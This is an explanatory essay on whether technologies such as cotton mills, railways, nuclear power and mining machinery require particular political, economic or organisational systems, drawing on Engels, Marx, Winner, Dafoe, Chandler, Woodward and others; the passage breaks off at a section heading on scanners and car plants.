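# Whether certain technologies require particular political, economic or organisational systems

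## What does it mean for a technology to require a political or economic system?

Some writers hold that certain technologies work only under a particular arrangement of rules, owners, funders and lines of authority. On this view, a railway needs a hierarchy, and nuclear power may need an authoritarian state. Others answer that the arrangement is a choice, because people can run the same technology in many ways. The dispute is at least as old as the steam-powered factory and now extends to the most capable AI systems. It matters for policy because a society that wants a technology must also accept any arrangement the technology really requires, but can change one that is only a habit or somebody's preference.

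Friedrich Engels made an early, blunt statement of the claim in *On Authority*, an 1872 essay against socialists who wanted to abolish authority altogether. He defined authority as "the imposition of the will of another upon ours". He supposed that a revolution had removed the capitalists and that the workers owned the land and factories in common. Engels thought authority would remain even then, and used a cotton mill to show why. Cotton passes through at least six operations before it becomes thread, mostly in different rooms. An engineer minds the steam engine, mechanics repair the machines, and other workers carry material between rooms. Because one engine drives the whole mill, the workers cannot each keep their own hours, so they must agree on hours and stick to them without exception. Questions about materials and methods also come up all day, and somebody has to make decisions that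 bind everyone else.

Engels saw the same need on the railway, where people must keep to exact times to avoid accidents. On a ship in danger, he wrote, every life depends on "the instantaneous and absolute obedience of all to the will of one". But this is the only one of his examples that needs a single commander. In the mill, a delegate or, if possible, a majority vote can settle matters, and on the railway a committee can. The requirement is therefore weaker than Engels's talk of despotic machinery suggests. Workers in a mill cannot each do as they please, but the requirement leaves open who decides, how they are chosen and whether the others can remove them.

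Engels's opponents replied that workers give their delegates a commission but no authority. He mocked this as a change of names. But a delegate whom the workers can recall differs from an owner's foreman, and Engels could ignore the difference only because he counted every binding decision as authority.

In *Capital Volume One*, Karl Marx expected machinery to weaken the old hierarchy at work. In the workshops before the factory, each worker spent a lifetime on one operation, and the operations were ranked by skill. Machines took over the skill. Because the machinery also supplied the motion, one worker could replace another at any moment without stopping the process, and Marx concluded that the old division of labour had lost its technical basis. Yet the factories he described had overseers, penalty books and fines. Marx blamed the owners for these, and called the factory code a "capitalistic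 caricature" of the regulation that large-scale work needs.

Marx accepted that large-scale labour needs some direction. An earlier chapter of *Capital Volume One* compares it to an orchestra, which needs a conductor, although a lone violinist does not. Marx distinguished this kind of direction from the control that owners exercise because their interests conflict with their workers'. In a passage from the third volume, reproduced in the blog commentary *Capital III, Chapter 23* (2016), he added that the conductor need not own the instruments, and that co-operative factories had shown that production could go on without the capitalist. Marx and Engels therefore agreed that somebody must direct, but Engels thought most of the factory's discipline came with the machinery, while Marx thought only part of it did.

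Engels was arguing about ships themselves, but Plato had long before used a ship as an analogy for the state. In *The Republic*, Socrates describes a ship whose captain is strong but a little deaf, short-sighted and a poor navigator. Sailors who have never studied navigation fight over the helm and dismiss the one true pilot as a star-gazer. Socrates's point is that whoever understands the seasons, stars and winds should steer, and that philosophers should likewise rule.

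Lewis Mumford (1964) drew a much wider connection in *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics*, arguing that two kinds of technology had existed side by side since the late Stone Age. Democratic technics was small-scale production by farmers and craftsmen who directed their own work. Authoritarian technics began around the fourth millennium BC, when kings forced thousands of people into work armies, military armies and bureaucracies, and Mumford thought it had returned with nuclear bombs, space rockets and computers. He traced the danger to democracy to human compulsions older than the wheel, not to any specific invention. His scheme is hard to use as evidence because he included forced mass organisation in his concept of authoritarian technics, which makes the link between the technology and the authority true by definition. To test such a claim, one has to describe the machine without mentioning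 the political or economic arrangement, then ask whether the machine can work without that arrangement.

### Winner's framework

*Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, by the political theorist Langdon Winner (1980), provides vocabulary that applies to most of this subject. Winner first set aside flexible technologies, which people could easily have designed or arranged differently with a different political result. He then turned to the harder claim that some technologies are inherently political, so that choosing them means choosing a form of political life. For any such claim, Winner asked how strongly the technology is linked to a political arrangement, and whether that arrangement exists within the technical system or in the society around it.

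A technology may *require* an arrangement, as a car requires wheels to run, or it may be *strongly compatible* with one, fitting it better than others but able to exist without it. Winner specified that the necessity in the first case is practical, not logical. A mill whose workers come and go as they like is conceivable, but it would not produce thread regularly. The conditions may also be *internal* to the organisation that runs the technology or *external*, in the surrounding economy or state. Combining the distinctions of strength and location gives four kinds of claim.

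| | Internal conditions | External conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Required | Engels: a cotton mill needs fixed hours and binding decisions, whoever owns it. | The environmentalist Denis Hayes, whom Winner quotes: safe reliance on nuclear power as the main energy source may be possible only in a totalitarian state. |
| Strongly compatible | Winner: many large technical systems fit centralised, hierarchical management. | Solar advocates of the 1970s: solar power suits a democratic and egalitarian society but does not need one. |

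The business historian Alfred Chandler had written that railways "demanded" administrative hierarchies. Winner thought the evidence showed that such hierarchies suited railways well, but he left open whether railways required them.

Many real claims are hard to classify. Winner also quotes the writer Jerry Mander, who said that anyone who accepts nuclear power plants also accepts a technical, industrial and military elite, since without "these people in charge" there could be no nuclear power. If Mander meant in charge of the power stations, the condition is internal and hardly alarming, but if he meant in charge of the country, it is external and would need far more evidence. All four kinds of claim are narrower than technological determinism, the family of views on which technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Someone can therefore believe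 that a mill needs fixed hours and still reject determinism entirely.

Winner's clearest case is the atom bomb. Winner argued that as long as bombs exist, they must be under a rigid, central chain of command, closed to any influence that might make their use unpredictable. Some disobedience is tolerable with most machines, since a mill that loses a morning's thread can make it up later, but one unauthorised act with a bomb could destroy a city. The argument rests on how lethal the weapon is, so an owner cannot get around it by accepting higher costs or slower work, as a mill owner perhaps could.

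Winner held that this internal condition applies whatever kind of regime owns the bomb. The record in 1980 fitted this claim, since the United States, Britain and France had nuclear weapons, and so did the Soviet Union and China. A democracy can therefore have an authoritarian organisation within it, although Winner warned that it must work to stop that organisation's habits from "spilling over" into political life. He doubted that such separations hold easily, and cited a study of American business leaders who had little patience with "one man, one vote" and judged government by the standards of the firm, though he called its findings far from conclusive. The findings also concern effects rather than requirements. A country might grow more authoritarian because it has bombs, or because it must guard plutonium, even if the technology could have worked without that change. Such an effect may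 still be a good reason to refuse a technology.

Winner presents the bomb as an obvious example of a technology that requires strict control, and compares no actual command systems. The case for strict control is still strong, but it does not establish how many people must agree to a launch or who may give the order.

### Levels and stages

"External" can describe anything from a patent law to a dictatorship, so it helps to specify whether an arrangement belongs to a single organisation, to an industry and the law that governs it, or to the form of government. Engels's mill concerns only the organisation, while Hayes's claim about nuclear power concerns the form of government. Winner's example of the mechanical tomato harvester falls between them. Each machine cost more than $50,000, and as it came into use the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s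 to about 600 in 1973. Winner judged that the machine was compatible only with highly concentrated growing, which is a claim about an industry. It implies nothing about how a farm manages its workers, and California's form of government did not change.

What a technology requires depends on the stage as much as the level, because inventing, building, operating and spreading it may each call for something different. Winner gives the example of a ship, which may well need one captain and an obedient crew at sea but needs only a caretaker at the dock. A writer whom Marx quotes thought monuments like the pyramids were possible only because one person or a few people controlled the revenues that fed the labourers. If so, building a pyramid required a very unequal society, even though almost nothing is needed to keep it standing.

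The tomato harvester's needs also changed between development and use. Researchers at the University of California, a public university, developed it, and private growers bought and ran it. A study of the farms alone would miss the public money behind the invention. But that money does not show that harvesting tomatoes requires the state, or that only a public university could have developed the machine. A claim that a technology "needs government" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a stage, such as development or use.

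### Testing the claim

A claim that a technology strictly requires something is easy to refute in principle, because one working counterexample is enough. English mill owners made such a claim about the machinery Engels would later use as an example. They maintained that any further cut in working hours must reduce output. The factory inspector Leonard Horner agreed in 1845 about cuts below twelve hours, reasoning that a competent owner already ran the machines at the highest safe speed. In 1847 Parliament passed the Ten Hours Act. Owners improved their engines and sped up their spindles and looms, and a report that Marx quotes found that the mills produced at least as much in the shorter day as they had in the longer one. Horner later cited his forecast as proof of how badly he had underestimated both the machinery and the workers, although inspectors believed that the faster pace was harming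 the workers' health. The machinery had not required a twelve-hour day. This did not refute Engels's claim, because he said that everyone in a mill must keep the same hours without specifying how many.

Pirate ships are a counterexample to the claim that a ship needs a captain with permanent and unaccountable power. Drawing on research by the economist Peter Leeson, The New Yorker's *The Pirates Code* describes crews that elected their captain and could depose him. The captain had total authority in battle. At other times the quartermaster, whom the crew also elected, handled food, discipline and the division of plunder, and a jury of crewmen interpreted the ship's rules. Times Higher Education's *Book of the week*, a review of Leeson's book, reports that pirate and merchant ships had different systems of government for economic reasons. Both sailed much the same seas with much the same sails.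 The example is consistent with Engels's view, because pirates still obeyed one man when their lives depended on it.

Strong compatibility is harder to refute, because a single counterexample is only weak evidence against it. A dictatorship that ran on solar panels would not contradict the solar advocates, who never said that solar power needs democracy. Testing their claim would require comparing many places to see whether the technology is cheaper, safer or more common under the arrangement that supposedly suits it.

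Even if every country runs a technology in the same way, the technology may not require it. There may be no alternative, but later adopters may also have copied the first builder's organisation along with its blueprints, in which case the countries are not independent evidence. Or somebody with power may have wanted the arrangement for other reasons. Winner describes how Cyrus McCormick II installed moulding machines in his Chicago plant in the 1880s, at an estimated cost of $500,000. Unskilled workers ran them, and the castings were worse and more expensive than before. McCormick abandoned the machines after three years, by which time he had used them to break the skilled moulders' union. A visitor to the plant in those years might well have concluded that modern casting required an unskilled, non-union workforce. Marx accused the economists of his day of a similar mistake about machinery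 in general. He argued that they had only seen capitalists use it, and so thought any other use impossible.

The opposite error is to treat the lack of a counterexample as proof that a technology requires a particular system. Perhaps nobody has tried the alternative, or those who tried lacked the money to do it properly. Deciding whether a counterexample works also takes judgement. Winner notes that defenders of worker self-management pointed to car-assembly teams in Sweden and worker-managed plants in Yugoslavia, but he declines to settle the matter because he considers it not solely empirical. People have to decide how much slower, more expensive or more dangerous a plant may become before they say that it no longer works in practice.

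It is often most useful to ask what job the arrangement does. A *functional equivalent* is a different arrangement that does the same necessary job. Marx's co-operative factory still needs direction, but a manager who answers to the workers can provide it instead of an owner. Pirates needed discipline and got it from an elected quartermaster. Where investors will not build something without protection against a ruinous loss, private insurance might replace a state guarantee, if insurers will sell enough of it. The tomato harvester needs a large acreage to pay for itself, but a co-operative of small growers, or a contractor who moves from farm to farm, could in principle supply that acreage without a large landowner.

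Each time someone finds a functional equivalent, the requirement still holds, but in a more general form. "A ship needs an absolute captain" becomes "a ship needs one person whom everyone obeys in a fight". This usually makes the claim more accurate, but the claim can become too general to be useful. It is true that complicated machines need some kind of organisation, but that doesn't help anyone choose between a state monopoly and a licensed private firm.

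## Why could people not simply choose another arrangement?

People who cannot run a technology under their preferred arrangement usually face one of four obstacles. The work may have to follow a common timetable, the technology may be too dangerous to leave unguarded, the smallest working version may cost more than they can raise, or rivals who organise differently may drive them out of business. All four can be overcome, but some are much harder to overcome than others.

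### Timing, hazards and start-up costs

Workers in Engels's cotton mill need common hours because the rooms share an engine and each room depends on the output of the one before, so a late worker can leave others idle. They need common hours only while the steps depend on each other from minute to minute, and engineers can often reduce that dependence. A stock of half-finished cotton between two rooms lets each work at its own pace for a while. Once factories gave each machine its own electric motor, the machines no longer had to start and stop together.

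Very large projects may not need a few people in control of the revenues, although the writer whom Marx quotes on the pyramids thought they did. Matthijs Maas's *No True Scotland* (2026), an essay on how technologies took different paths in different societies, offers Silbury Hill as a counterexample. Subsistence farmers in Neolithic England, without any prominent hierarchy, built this mound at about the time of the Giza pyramids. Its volume matches only that of the smallest of the three main pyramids, but an archaeologist whom Maas cites estimated that it took at least as large a share of the society's output as the space programme took of America's. The example is suggestive but not decisive, because powerful chiefs may have left no trace. It also may not apply to mills, because absent workers disrupt the running of a mill more than the building of a mound.

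The argument from hazards differs from the argument from timing because a dangerous machine may run well with nobody guarding it. It holds that some harms are too large to accept even once, so people cannot learn by trial and error and must prevent the accident or theft beforehand. To do that, they must decide who may handle the machine or its fuel, check on those people and have the power to stop them. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, then director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, explained Winner's contrast between nuclear and solar power in these terms in a 2025 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

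But a government that does not mind the danger can leave its fuel badly guarded and still get electricity, so the guards are needed only for safe use. Engineers may also be able to reduce the danger, perhaps by choosing a fuel that is harder to turn into a weapon.

Start-up costs restrict the choice when even the smallest working version of a technology is expensive and earns nothing until it is finished, because only a state, a very large company or a big group of investors can then pay for it. Sweden's first railways look like a clear example. Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* describes how the Swedish parliament had rejected state funding for more than 25 years by 1853. Count Adolph von Rosen twice obtained royal permission in the 1840s to build lines with private capital, but failed both times. Sweden got its railways only after the state decided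 to invest.

Yet British companies had already built a large network with private money. The failure in Sweden had more to do with how much capital Swedish promoters could raise in the 1840s than with railways themselves. The Swedish state built the main lines and guaranteed the foreign loans of private companies that built others. For those private lines, the guarantee served the same purpose as public ownership.

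### Competition

Competition can rule out a workable arrangement. People may be free to choose how they run a machine, but others who run it more cheaply, or get more military strength from it, can eventually take their customers or their land. Dafoe (2015), in *On Technological Determinism*, used this idea to defend determinism. He complained that scholars mostly used the term "determinism" to dismiss other people's claims, and argued that it names a valuable perspective.

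In the interview, Dafoe distinguished several kinds of determinism. *Technological politics* is the easiest to accept. People build their political aims into things, as when planners gave Paris straight boulevards that helped cavalry to reach rioters. The technology then shapes society, but people have still chosen it. *Technological momentum* means that a system becomes harder to change as people invest money in it, though the early choices remain open. On the *unintended consequences* view, nobody controls the direction of change because people cannot foresee what their inventions will do, but this does not imply any particular outcome. None of these would explain why a technology should lead to the same arrangement everywhere. Explaining that requires the stronger claim that societies converge in the long run, whatever individuals want.

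Dafoe thinks that people have disagreed over this stronger claim partly because they work at different scales. Researchers who study a single workshop see people arguing, changing their minds and making mistakes. Those who compare centuries see transport speeds and energy use rising largely regardless of what anyone planned. Smith (1994), in the essay collection *Does Technology Drive History?*, writes that historians who look closely at where technologies come from generally conclude that technologies are social products, open to democratic control. Dafoe replies by analogy that a scientist who studies wind and ripples would be wrong to dismiss a colleague who has noticed that the sea rises and falls with the moon, even if the colleague cannot yet explain why. But an unexplained pattern is weak evidence, so Dafoe needed a mechanism.

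Dafoe explains this through competition between groups, in a theory he calls *military-economic adaptationism*. Groups try different ways of organising themselves around a technology, and every group needs resources to keep going. If one finds a way that makes it richer or better armed, its neighbours must copy it or gradually lose resources to it. Over time, the surviving groups come to resemble each other. Dafoe responded to the old saying that technology merely opens a door: "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". He presents this as a special case of a broader theory, *sociotechnical selectionism*, which also covers selection by culture and local preferences. People have more room to choose where military and economic pressure is weak.

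Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for about 250 years. They brought the gunsmiths together in one place and paid them not to make guns. Lords still kept guns in their armouries and villagers used them against animals, so Dafoe's claim that Japan lost the technology is too strong. But Japanese weapons did fall far behind European ones, and because Japan was an island, it could safely let this happen for a long time. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade. After fifteen years of upheaval, a new government under the emperor set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

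Competition plainly ended Japan's old arrangement, but it is less clear that it determined the new one, since the industrial powers had different political systems. Perry came from a federal republic, and the officials Japan sent to study the industrial powers in the 1870s also visited parliamentary and autocratic monarchies.

Competition between states can favour opposite arrangements in different conditions. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional Selection in International Relations*, argued that sovereign territorial states had competitive advantages over other kinds of political organisation, partly because their more rational economies went with a greater capacity to wage war. But *War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* reports that competition produces larger, more decentralised empires in low-density systems of states, and larger, more centralised states in high-density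 ones.

Dafoe's theory is also hard to test, because people respond to threats they merely expect. He compares them to aircraft designers, who test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of waiting for a crash. That is plausible, but a leader who centralises an industry out of fear of rivals looks much like one who believes in centralisation and uses the rivals as an excuse.

### A worked example

The stronger the competition, the more it narrows the choice. Suppose a centrally managed factory makes a product for $100 a unit, including a normal return for its investors, and a worker-run factory with the same machines makes it for $110. Each sells a million units a year, and the worker-run factory has $30 million in reserve.

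| Conditions | Price | Central factory's margin | Worker-run factory's margin | Result for the worker-run factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong competition | $100 | $0 | −$10 | Loses $10 million a year and runs out of money after three years |
| Weak competition | $120 | $20 | $10 | Makes $10 million a year and survives |
| Strong competition, with a $10 subsidy | $100 | $0 | $0 | Survives for as long as somebody pays the subsidy |

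The machines and the cost gap are the same in every row, but only in the first does central management look like a requirement.

Even in the weak market, the worker-run factory may grow more slowly than the central one. Suppose both factories reinvest all their profits, the price stays at $120, and each extra unit of yearly capacity costs $200. The central factory then grows by 10 per cent a year and the worker-run factory by 5 per cent. After 20 years, the worker-run factory's share of their combined output has fallen from half to about 28 per cent, although it has never made a loss. In Winner's terms, this technology is strongly compatible with central management but does not require it.

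The subsidy costs $10 million a year, or $100 million if worker-run factories supply ten million units. A rich country could easily pay that for something its voters cared about. But it would then have less to spend against its own rivals, so the competition would shift from factories to countries. If the product were artillery shells and the country were at war, a 10 per cent gap could matter a great deal. The strength of this kind of requirement depends on the strength of the competition behind it. Anyone who says that competition leaves no choice should be able to say roughly how big the cost gap is and how long somebody could afford to cover it. A subsidy would not help, however, if the worker-run factory could not make the product at all.

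Dafoe, drawing on the historian Thomas Hughes, describes how Britain kept small local electricity systems, which arguably suited its idea of democracy, until they became too expensive. He dates the change to the Second World War, but Parliament had set up a board in 1926 to build a national grid. The board linked the more efficient power stations, while local councils and private companies went on owning them until nationalisation in 1948. The stations had to be connected to make electricity cheaper, but for two decades this was possible without a single owner.

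### Do countries adopt technology faster under pressure?

Milner and Solstad tested part of this mechanism on two centuries of data. They asked why countries adopt new technology at all, since established industries usually resist it and often get governments to block it. They argue that governments override this resistance when they fear other countries.

In their model, a government decides how much support, *s*, to give a new technology. Firms lobby against it and consumers lobby for it. In equilibrium the government chooses the *s* that maximises

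3*V*(*s*; *τ*) + *g*<sub>f</sub>(*s*) + *g*<sub>c</sub>(*s*).

Here *g*<sub>f</sub> is the technology's value to firms, which falls as support rises, and *g*<sub>c</sub> is its value to consumers, which rises with support. *V* is the expected result of disputes with other countries. It counts three times because the government, the firms and the consumers all suffer if the country loses. Competition is measured by *τ* = *p*/*γ*, where *p* is the chance of a dispute and *γ* is the spread of strength among possible opponents. When the spread is narrow, more opponents are close to the country in strength, so a little more technology often changes the outcome, and even firms that dislike the technology have less reason to fight it.

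To measure how concentrated world power was, Milner and Solstad took each state's average share of six world totals: population, urban population, military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, and energy use. Their index is 0 if all states have equal shares and 1 if a single state has everything. They compared it with yearly growth in the per-person use of 20 technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, from 1820 to 2008. The main analysis has 82,567 observations, each covering one technology in one country in one year. They stopped counting a technology once its leading user began to use less of it, so that a country would not be rated as less advanced for sending fewer telegrams after the telephone arrived.

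Milner and Solstad found that countries adopted technology faster when power was less concentrated among states. A fall of one standard deviation in the concentration index, from 0.28 to 0.24, was associated with a rise in the adoption rate from 4.26 to 5.6 per cent a year, or about 31 per cent. The association was about 20 per cent stronger when they left out televisions and cash machines, which are of little use against a foreign rival. Changes in concentration also helped to predict later changes in adoption, but not the other way round. They acknowledge that this shows the order of the changes but does not prove cause and effect.

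The index has one value a year for the whole world, so the 82,567 observations contain fewer than 200 yearly values, and anything else that changed worldwide at the same time could explain the relationship. Milner and Solstad found the same relationship in 188 yearly world averages, and it held when they controlled for the spread of democracy and the pace of invention. But there is only one world history to test, and they could not rule out every other shared trend.

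Milner and Solstad measured how fast countries adopted machines, not how they organised them. In Sweden, the Crimean War of 1853 to 1856 helped to persuade parliament to pay for railways, and a leading supporter compared the lines to fortifications. Britain fought in that war, but its railways stayed in private hands. Rivalry may well push countries to adopt a technology without pushing them all to run it the same way. Milner and Solstad also found that countries adopted technology somewhat faster as they became more democratic, which counts against any general claim that modern technology favours authoritarian rule.

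### The constructivist objection

Constructivist scholars argue that technology is partly the result of social choices, so it cannot be a fixed cause that determines an arrangement. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker made the case in 1984 with a study of the bicycle. The fashionable bicycle of the 1870s had a huge front wheel. Athletic young men admired it as fast and daring, while many women and older riders thought it dangerous, so these groups disagreed about what would count as an improvement. Inventors offered the air-filled tyre as a cure for vibration, but racing cyclists saw no need for it until riders using it began to win races. The low-wheeled bicycle with air tyres seems the obvious design today only because those disagreements have ended.

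A determinist can accept all this and still point out that cyclists around the world ended up with much the same bicycle. Independent inventors also often hit on the same idea at about the same time. Kelly (2010) cites the psychologist Dean Simonton's mapping of parallel discovery across 1,546 cases of invention, and takes it as a sign that inventors are largely interchangeable. Dafoe adds that close-up studies are bound to miss military competition, because wars are rare at that scale but common over centuries. But these replies mostly concern the devices, and different economic systems can produce much the same device, as private firms in England and state factories in communist China did with bicycles.

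David Noble's *Forces of Production* (1984) describes a choice between two ways of automating machine tools in the United States after the Second World War. With record-playback, a skilled machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements, and the machine then repeated them. With numerical control, engineers worked out the movements from drawings, so the programming could move from the shop floor to an office. The US Air Force paid for much of the development of numerical control and bought machines for its contractors. Noble argued that managers and officers favoured numerical control partly because they expected it to take control of production away from machinists and their unions.

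Determinists reply that numerical control could cut complicated aircraft parts that no machinist could guide by hand. This was a real advantage, but most workshops did not make such parts, and for years many could not afford the machines. The two methods never competed fairly in the market because the Air Force was paying for numerical control. In the worked example, a subsidy rescued the more expensive arrangement. If Noble is right, public money helped one method so much that its rival later looked unworkable. Numerical control also left open who should write the programs, since later versions let machinists write them at the machine.

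Constructivists also worry that people call a technology inevitable to excuse themselves for building it. The Cosmos Institute accuses the AI company Mechanize of this, because Mechanize wrote that "we do not control our technological trajectory". Dafoe answers that reformers with a naive view of what is possible will waste their effort where the competitive pressure against them is just as strong. A company may be right that a rival would build the technology anyway and still be responsible for how it builds its own.

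### Lock-in and different paths

*Lock-in* can make an early choice look like a necessity. People adopt an arrangement, perhaps by accident, then buy equipment, train staff and write laws to suit it, until changing costs more than staying. A factory would probably switch to a new arrangement that cost $30 million to introduce but saved $10 million a year, because it would recover the money in three years. But if the new arrangement works only when suppliers, customers and regulators change too, no factory can switch alone, and the old arrangement may last for decades. Dafoe gives the example of American cities. Once people have built homes and shops far apart, it is hard to create a dense, walkable centre.

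Dafoe suspects that people overuse lock-in as an explanation. He thinks that costs and benefits usually mattered more than early accidents, and that heavy investment in a different path would often have made little difference. This is his judgement, not a count of cases. To test whether lock-in explains the arrangement around a particular technology, one can look at latecomers, who have no old equipment or laws to protect. If they all choose the same arrangement anyway, lock-in is a less likely explanation, unless they bought their machines and training from the pioneers.

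Maas's premodern cases are valuable because societies that had little or no contact with each other avoid that problem. Maas had earlier listed about 160 possible cases in which people delayed, restrained or abandoned a technology, though he noted that many needed further analysis. *No True Scotland* adds examples of societies that combined technologies and institutions in unexpected ways. Cahokia, in North America, developed a complex hierarchy without writing. The Indus Valley civilisation had cities, trade and a script, but was much more egalitarian than other early states.

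Maas argues that the usual tests for a true civilisation, which a determinist might use to exclude such technological societies, are arbitrary or circular. If only societies with stone monuments and standing armies count as civilisations, then every civilisation has had them by definition. The surviving evidence also understates the variety of past societies. In the second century CE, for example, the Kushan built wooden towers at least 400 feet tall in what is now Peshawar, but fire destroyed them completely.

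Maas takes more seriously the view that only the path to the industrial revolution matters. He quotes the economist Robert Heilbroner, who thought that technical change followed a more predictable path in nineteenth-century America than in ancient China or Rome because capitalism guided it. Maas answers that historians disagree about what caused the industrial revolution, so nobody can say which earlier technologies led to it, and that premodern societies were hardly static. But Heilbroner's point fits the factory example well. Where competition was weaker, costly arrangements could last longer, so we would expect more variety. If archaeologists have read the remains correctly, Maas's cases refute the claim that a city or a huge monument always needs a powerful ruler. They don't show how many of those arrangements could survive modern markets and armies.

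## Do complex or dangerous machines need a strict hierarchy?

Alfred Chandler's *The Visible Hand* (1977), a history of American business, makes the best-known historical argument that a machine forced people into a hierarchy. Chandler held that until about 1840 most American firms were small enough for their owners to supervise in person, and that railways then made this impossible.

### Railways and middle managers

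Chandler's account begins with a head-on collision between two trains on the Western Railroad of Massachusetts in October 1841, which killed a conductor and a passenger. The line had a single track, so trains going in opposite directions had to wait for each other at agreed passing places. Railways did not yet use the telegraph, and nobody could warn a driver that another train was late. The company responded by splitting the line into three divisions. Each division had separate officials in charge of the trains, the track and the locomotives, who answered to a headquarters in Springfield. Chandler regarded this as the first formal structure of salaried managers in an American business.

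Longer lines were even harder to supervise in person. One superintendent could oversee a fifty-mile line, but according to *Managing Big Business*, the Erie Railroad of the 1850s had four thousand employees spread over five hundred miles of track. Daniel McCallum, its general superintendent, divided the line into sections and gave each its own superintendent, a middle manager who ran operations there and sent detailed reports to head office. Other large railways copied the system. Chandler's earlier article *The Railroads* (1965) traces the basic form of the modern American corporation to such solutions.

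Chandler then extended the argument to manufacturing. *Elaborations, Revisions, Dissents*, John's 1997 review of Chandler's influence, describes how Chandler surveyed every American industrial company with assets of more than $20 million in 1917. These companies were concentrated in a few industries, such as oil refining and steel, and scarce in others, such as textiles and shoes. He attributed this pattern to machinery that could produce huge volumes cheaply, but only if managers scheduled a steady flow of materials through it. The survey is good evidence that technology mattered, because firms in all these industries operated in the same country, under broadly the same laws.

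Chandler's history is weaker evidence that technology required one particular form of organisation. As Winner pointed out, Chandler showed that the small family firm could not cope in most cases, which rules out only one alternative. According to John, Chandler had little patience with hypothetical alternatives, but some real ones existed. British railway companies set up a clearing house in 1842 to divide the fares when a passenger travelled over several companies' lines, so a long journey did not require a single company to run the whole route. Other historians have explained the size of American firms differently. Charles McCurdy argued that lawyers for the Singer sewing-machine company and the big meatpackers had to win a national market in court before such firms could flourish, and case studies of the mergers around 1900 suggest that many owners wanted control of the market more than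 efficiency.

Railways may not have been the first American organisation with middle managers. John found that the postal service had a three-level hierarchy decades earlier. From 1800, managers at regional distribution centres co-ordinated the sorting of mail that travelled by stagecoach. This contradicts Chandler's chronology but supports a broader version of his claim. Whether they use trains or coaches, people who must move thousands of items over long distances on a schedule, and cannot see what their colleagues are doing, need somebody in the middle to co-ordinate them.

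The precise form of that co-ordination may owe more to copying than to technical need. Charles O'Connell showed that the US Army's engineers helped to develop the *line-and-staff* principle before American companies adopted it. Under this principle, some officers give orders and others provide specialist advice. The labour historian Walter Licht argued that railway bureaucracy grew out of personal interests and conflict as well as reason. Single-track railways did need a timetable and somebody whose orders every driver obeyed, but Chandler's evidence does not establish that the rest of the company had to be organised like an army.

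### Woodward's factories

Researchers have to compare many organisations, or find the same machine under different management, to separate what a technology requires from what managers happen to copy. Joan Woodward, a British sociologist, took the first approach in the 1950s, surveying 100 manufacturers in south Essex. Dawson (1992), in *Technology*, explains that Woodward could make little sense of the differences between the firms until she grouped them by how they made things. Her eleven-point scale ran from firms that made single items to order, such as suits, through large-batch and mass producers, to process plants that made liquids, gases or crystals in a continuous flow.

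In *Industrial Organization* (1965), Woodward reported that the number of management levels rose along the scale, from three in the typical unit and small-batch firm to four in mass production and six in process production. Mass producers tended to have formal rules and sharply defined duties, while unit and process firms were more informal. The process plants therefore had the most levels of management but not the strictest hierarchies. Woodward thought that automatic controls reduced the need for close supervision and so improved relations between workers and managers.

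Woodward also found that firms closest to the typical structure for their group did better financially. This is a claim of strong compatibility, since unusual firms existed and some presumably made money. It also rests on a survey of one area at one time, and successful firms may have been freer to choose their structure. Later work supports at least part of the pattern. In *Technology and Span of Control*, Collins and Hull (1986) studied 95 New Jersey manufacturers and described the curved relationship between Woodward's scale and the number of workers under each supervisor as widely replicated.

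The link between technology and organisation is weakest in the middle of the scale, where Woodward thought managers had more choice. There, she wrote, technology did less to determine organisation than to "define the limits within which it could be determined". The link may also hold in only some parts of a firm. Dawson reports that later researchers found technology closely related to the numbers and organisation of inspection and maintenance staff, who work near the machines, but not to those of specialists further away.

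Duncan Gallie's study of four BP oil refineries, two in France and two in England, shows how much relations between managers and workers can depend on the country. In each country he compared a relatively advanced refinery with a relatively backward one. He found that advanced automation was "perfectly compatible with radically dissimilar levels of social integration" and with different kinds of trade unionism. In England managers negotiated much of the organisation of work with shop stewards, while in France they kept more of those decisions to themselves.

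### One coal seam, two organisations

The machines were more closely matched in a study of British coal mining. In *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared two *longwall* units, in which miners removed coal along a continuous face. Both units worked the same seam, at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology. Over a cycle of three shifts, miners cut under the coal and blasted it loose, shovelled it on to a conveyor, then moved the conveyor and roof supports forward. Because the pits raised coal to the surface only at certain times, neither team could choose its own hours, much like the workers in Engels's mill.

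The conventional unit had 38 men in 14 groups, each with one main task and its own pay. The composite unit had 41 men in a single team. They shared their pay equally and rotated between tasks and shifts under a system they had devised.

| | Conventional unit | Composite unit |
|---|---|---|
| Face time spent on work outside the normal cycle | 32% | Under 1% |
| Possible shifts lost to absence | 20.0% | 8.2% |
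| Cycles behind schedule after the coal-filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Weeks run without missing a cut | 12 | 65 |
| Output per man per shift | 3.5 tons | 5.3 tons |
| Output as a share of estimated potential | 67% | 95% |

Trist and colleagues traced the gap to how the conventional unit divided its work and pay. Management paid the cutters by the yard, so they did not mind leaving coal that others would have to dig out. The men who shovelled coal earned by the ton and took little care over where they put the roof supports, which made work for the men who moved the equipment later. Hardly anyone complained, because the company paid extra for the extra work. When the cycle fell behind, only managers could correct it, by paying one group to finish another's job or by sending in more men. On the composite unit, miners who finished early started on the next task. Much of the supervision that the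 conventional unit seemed to need therefore dealt with problems caused by its own division of labour.

The comparison is inexact. The composite unit worked a thicker layer of coal, averaging 26 inches against 21, and had a more effective haulage system. The estimates of potential allow for the different seam conditions, but the figures of 67 and 95 per cent do not allow for haulage. The two units also differed in pay and teamwork, so the results cannot show how much each contributed. Even if the true gap was much smaller, the composite unit shows that longwall machinery did not require miners to specialise under close supervision.

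The conventional form was more common than composite working. If composite working was better, a lack of competition may explain why it did not spread further. The British coal industry was state-owned by then, so no rival company could use the better method to take customers from a badly organised pit. This fits Dafoe's view that groups have more room to keep an inefficient arrangement where competitive pressure is weak, although here the inefficient arrangement was the more hierarchical one.

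### Scanners and car plants

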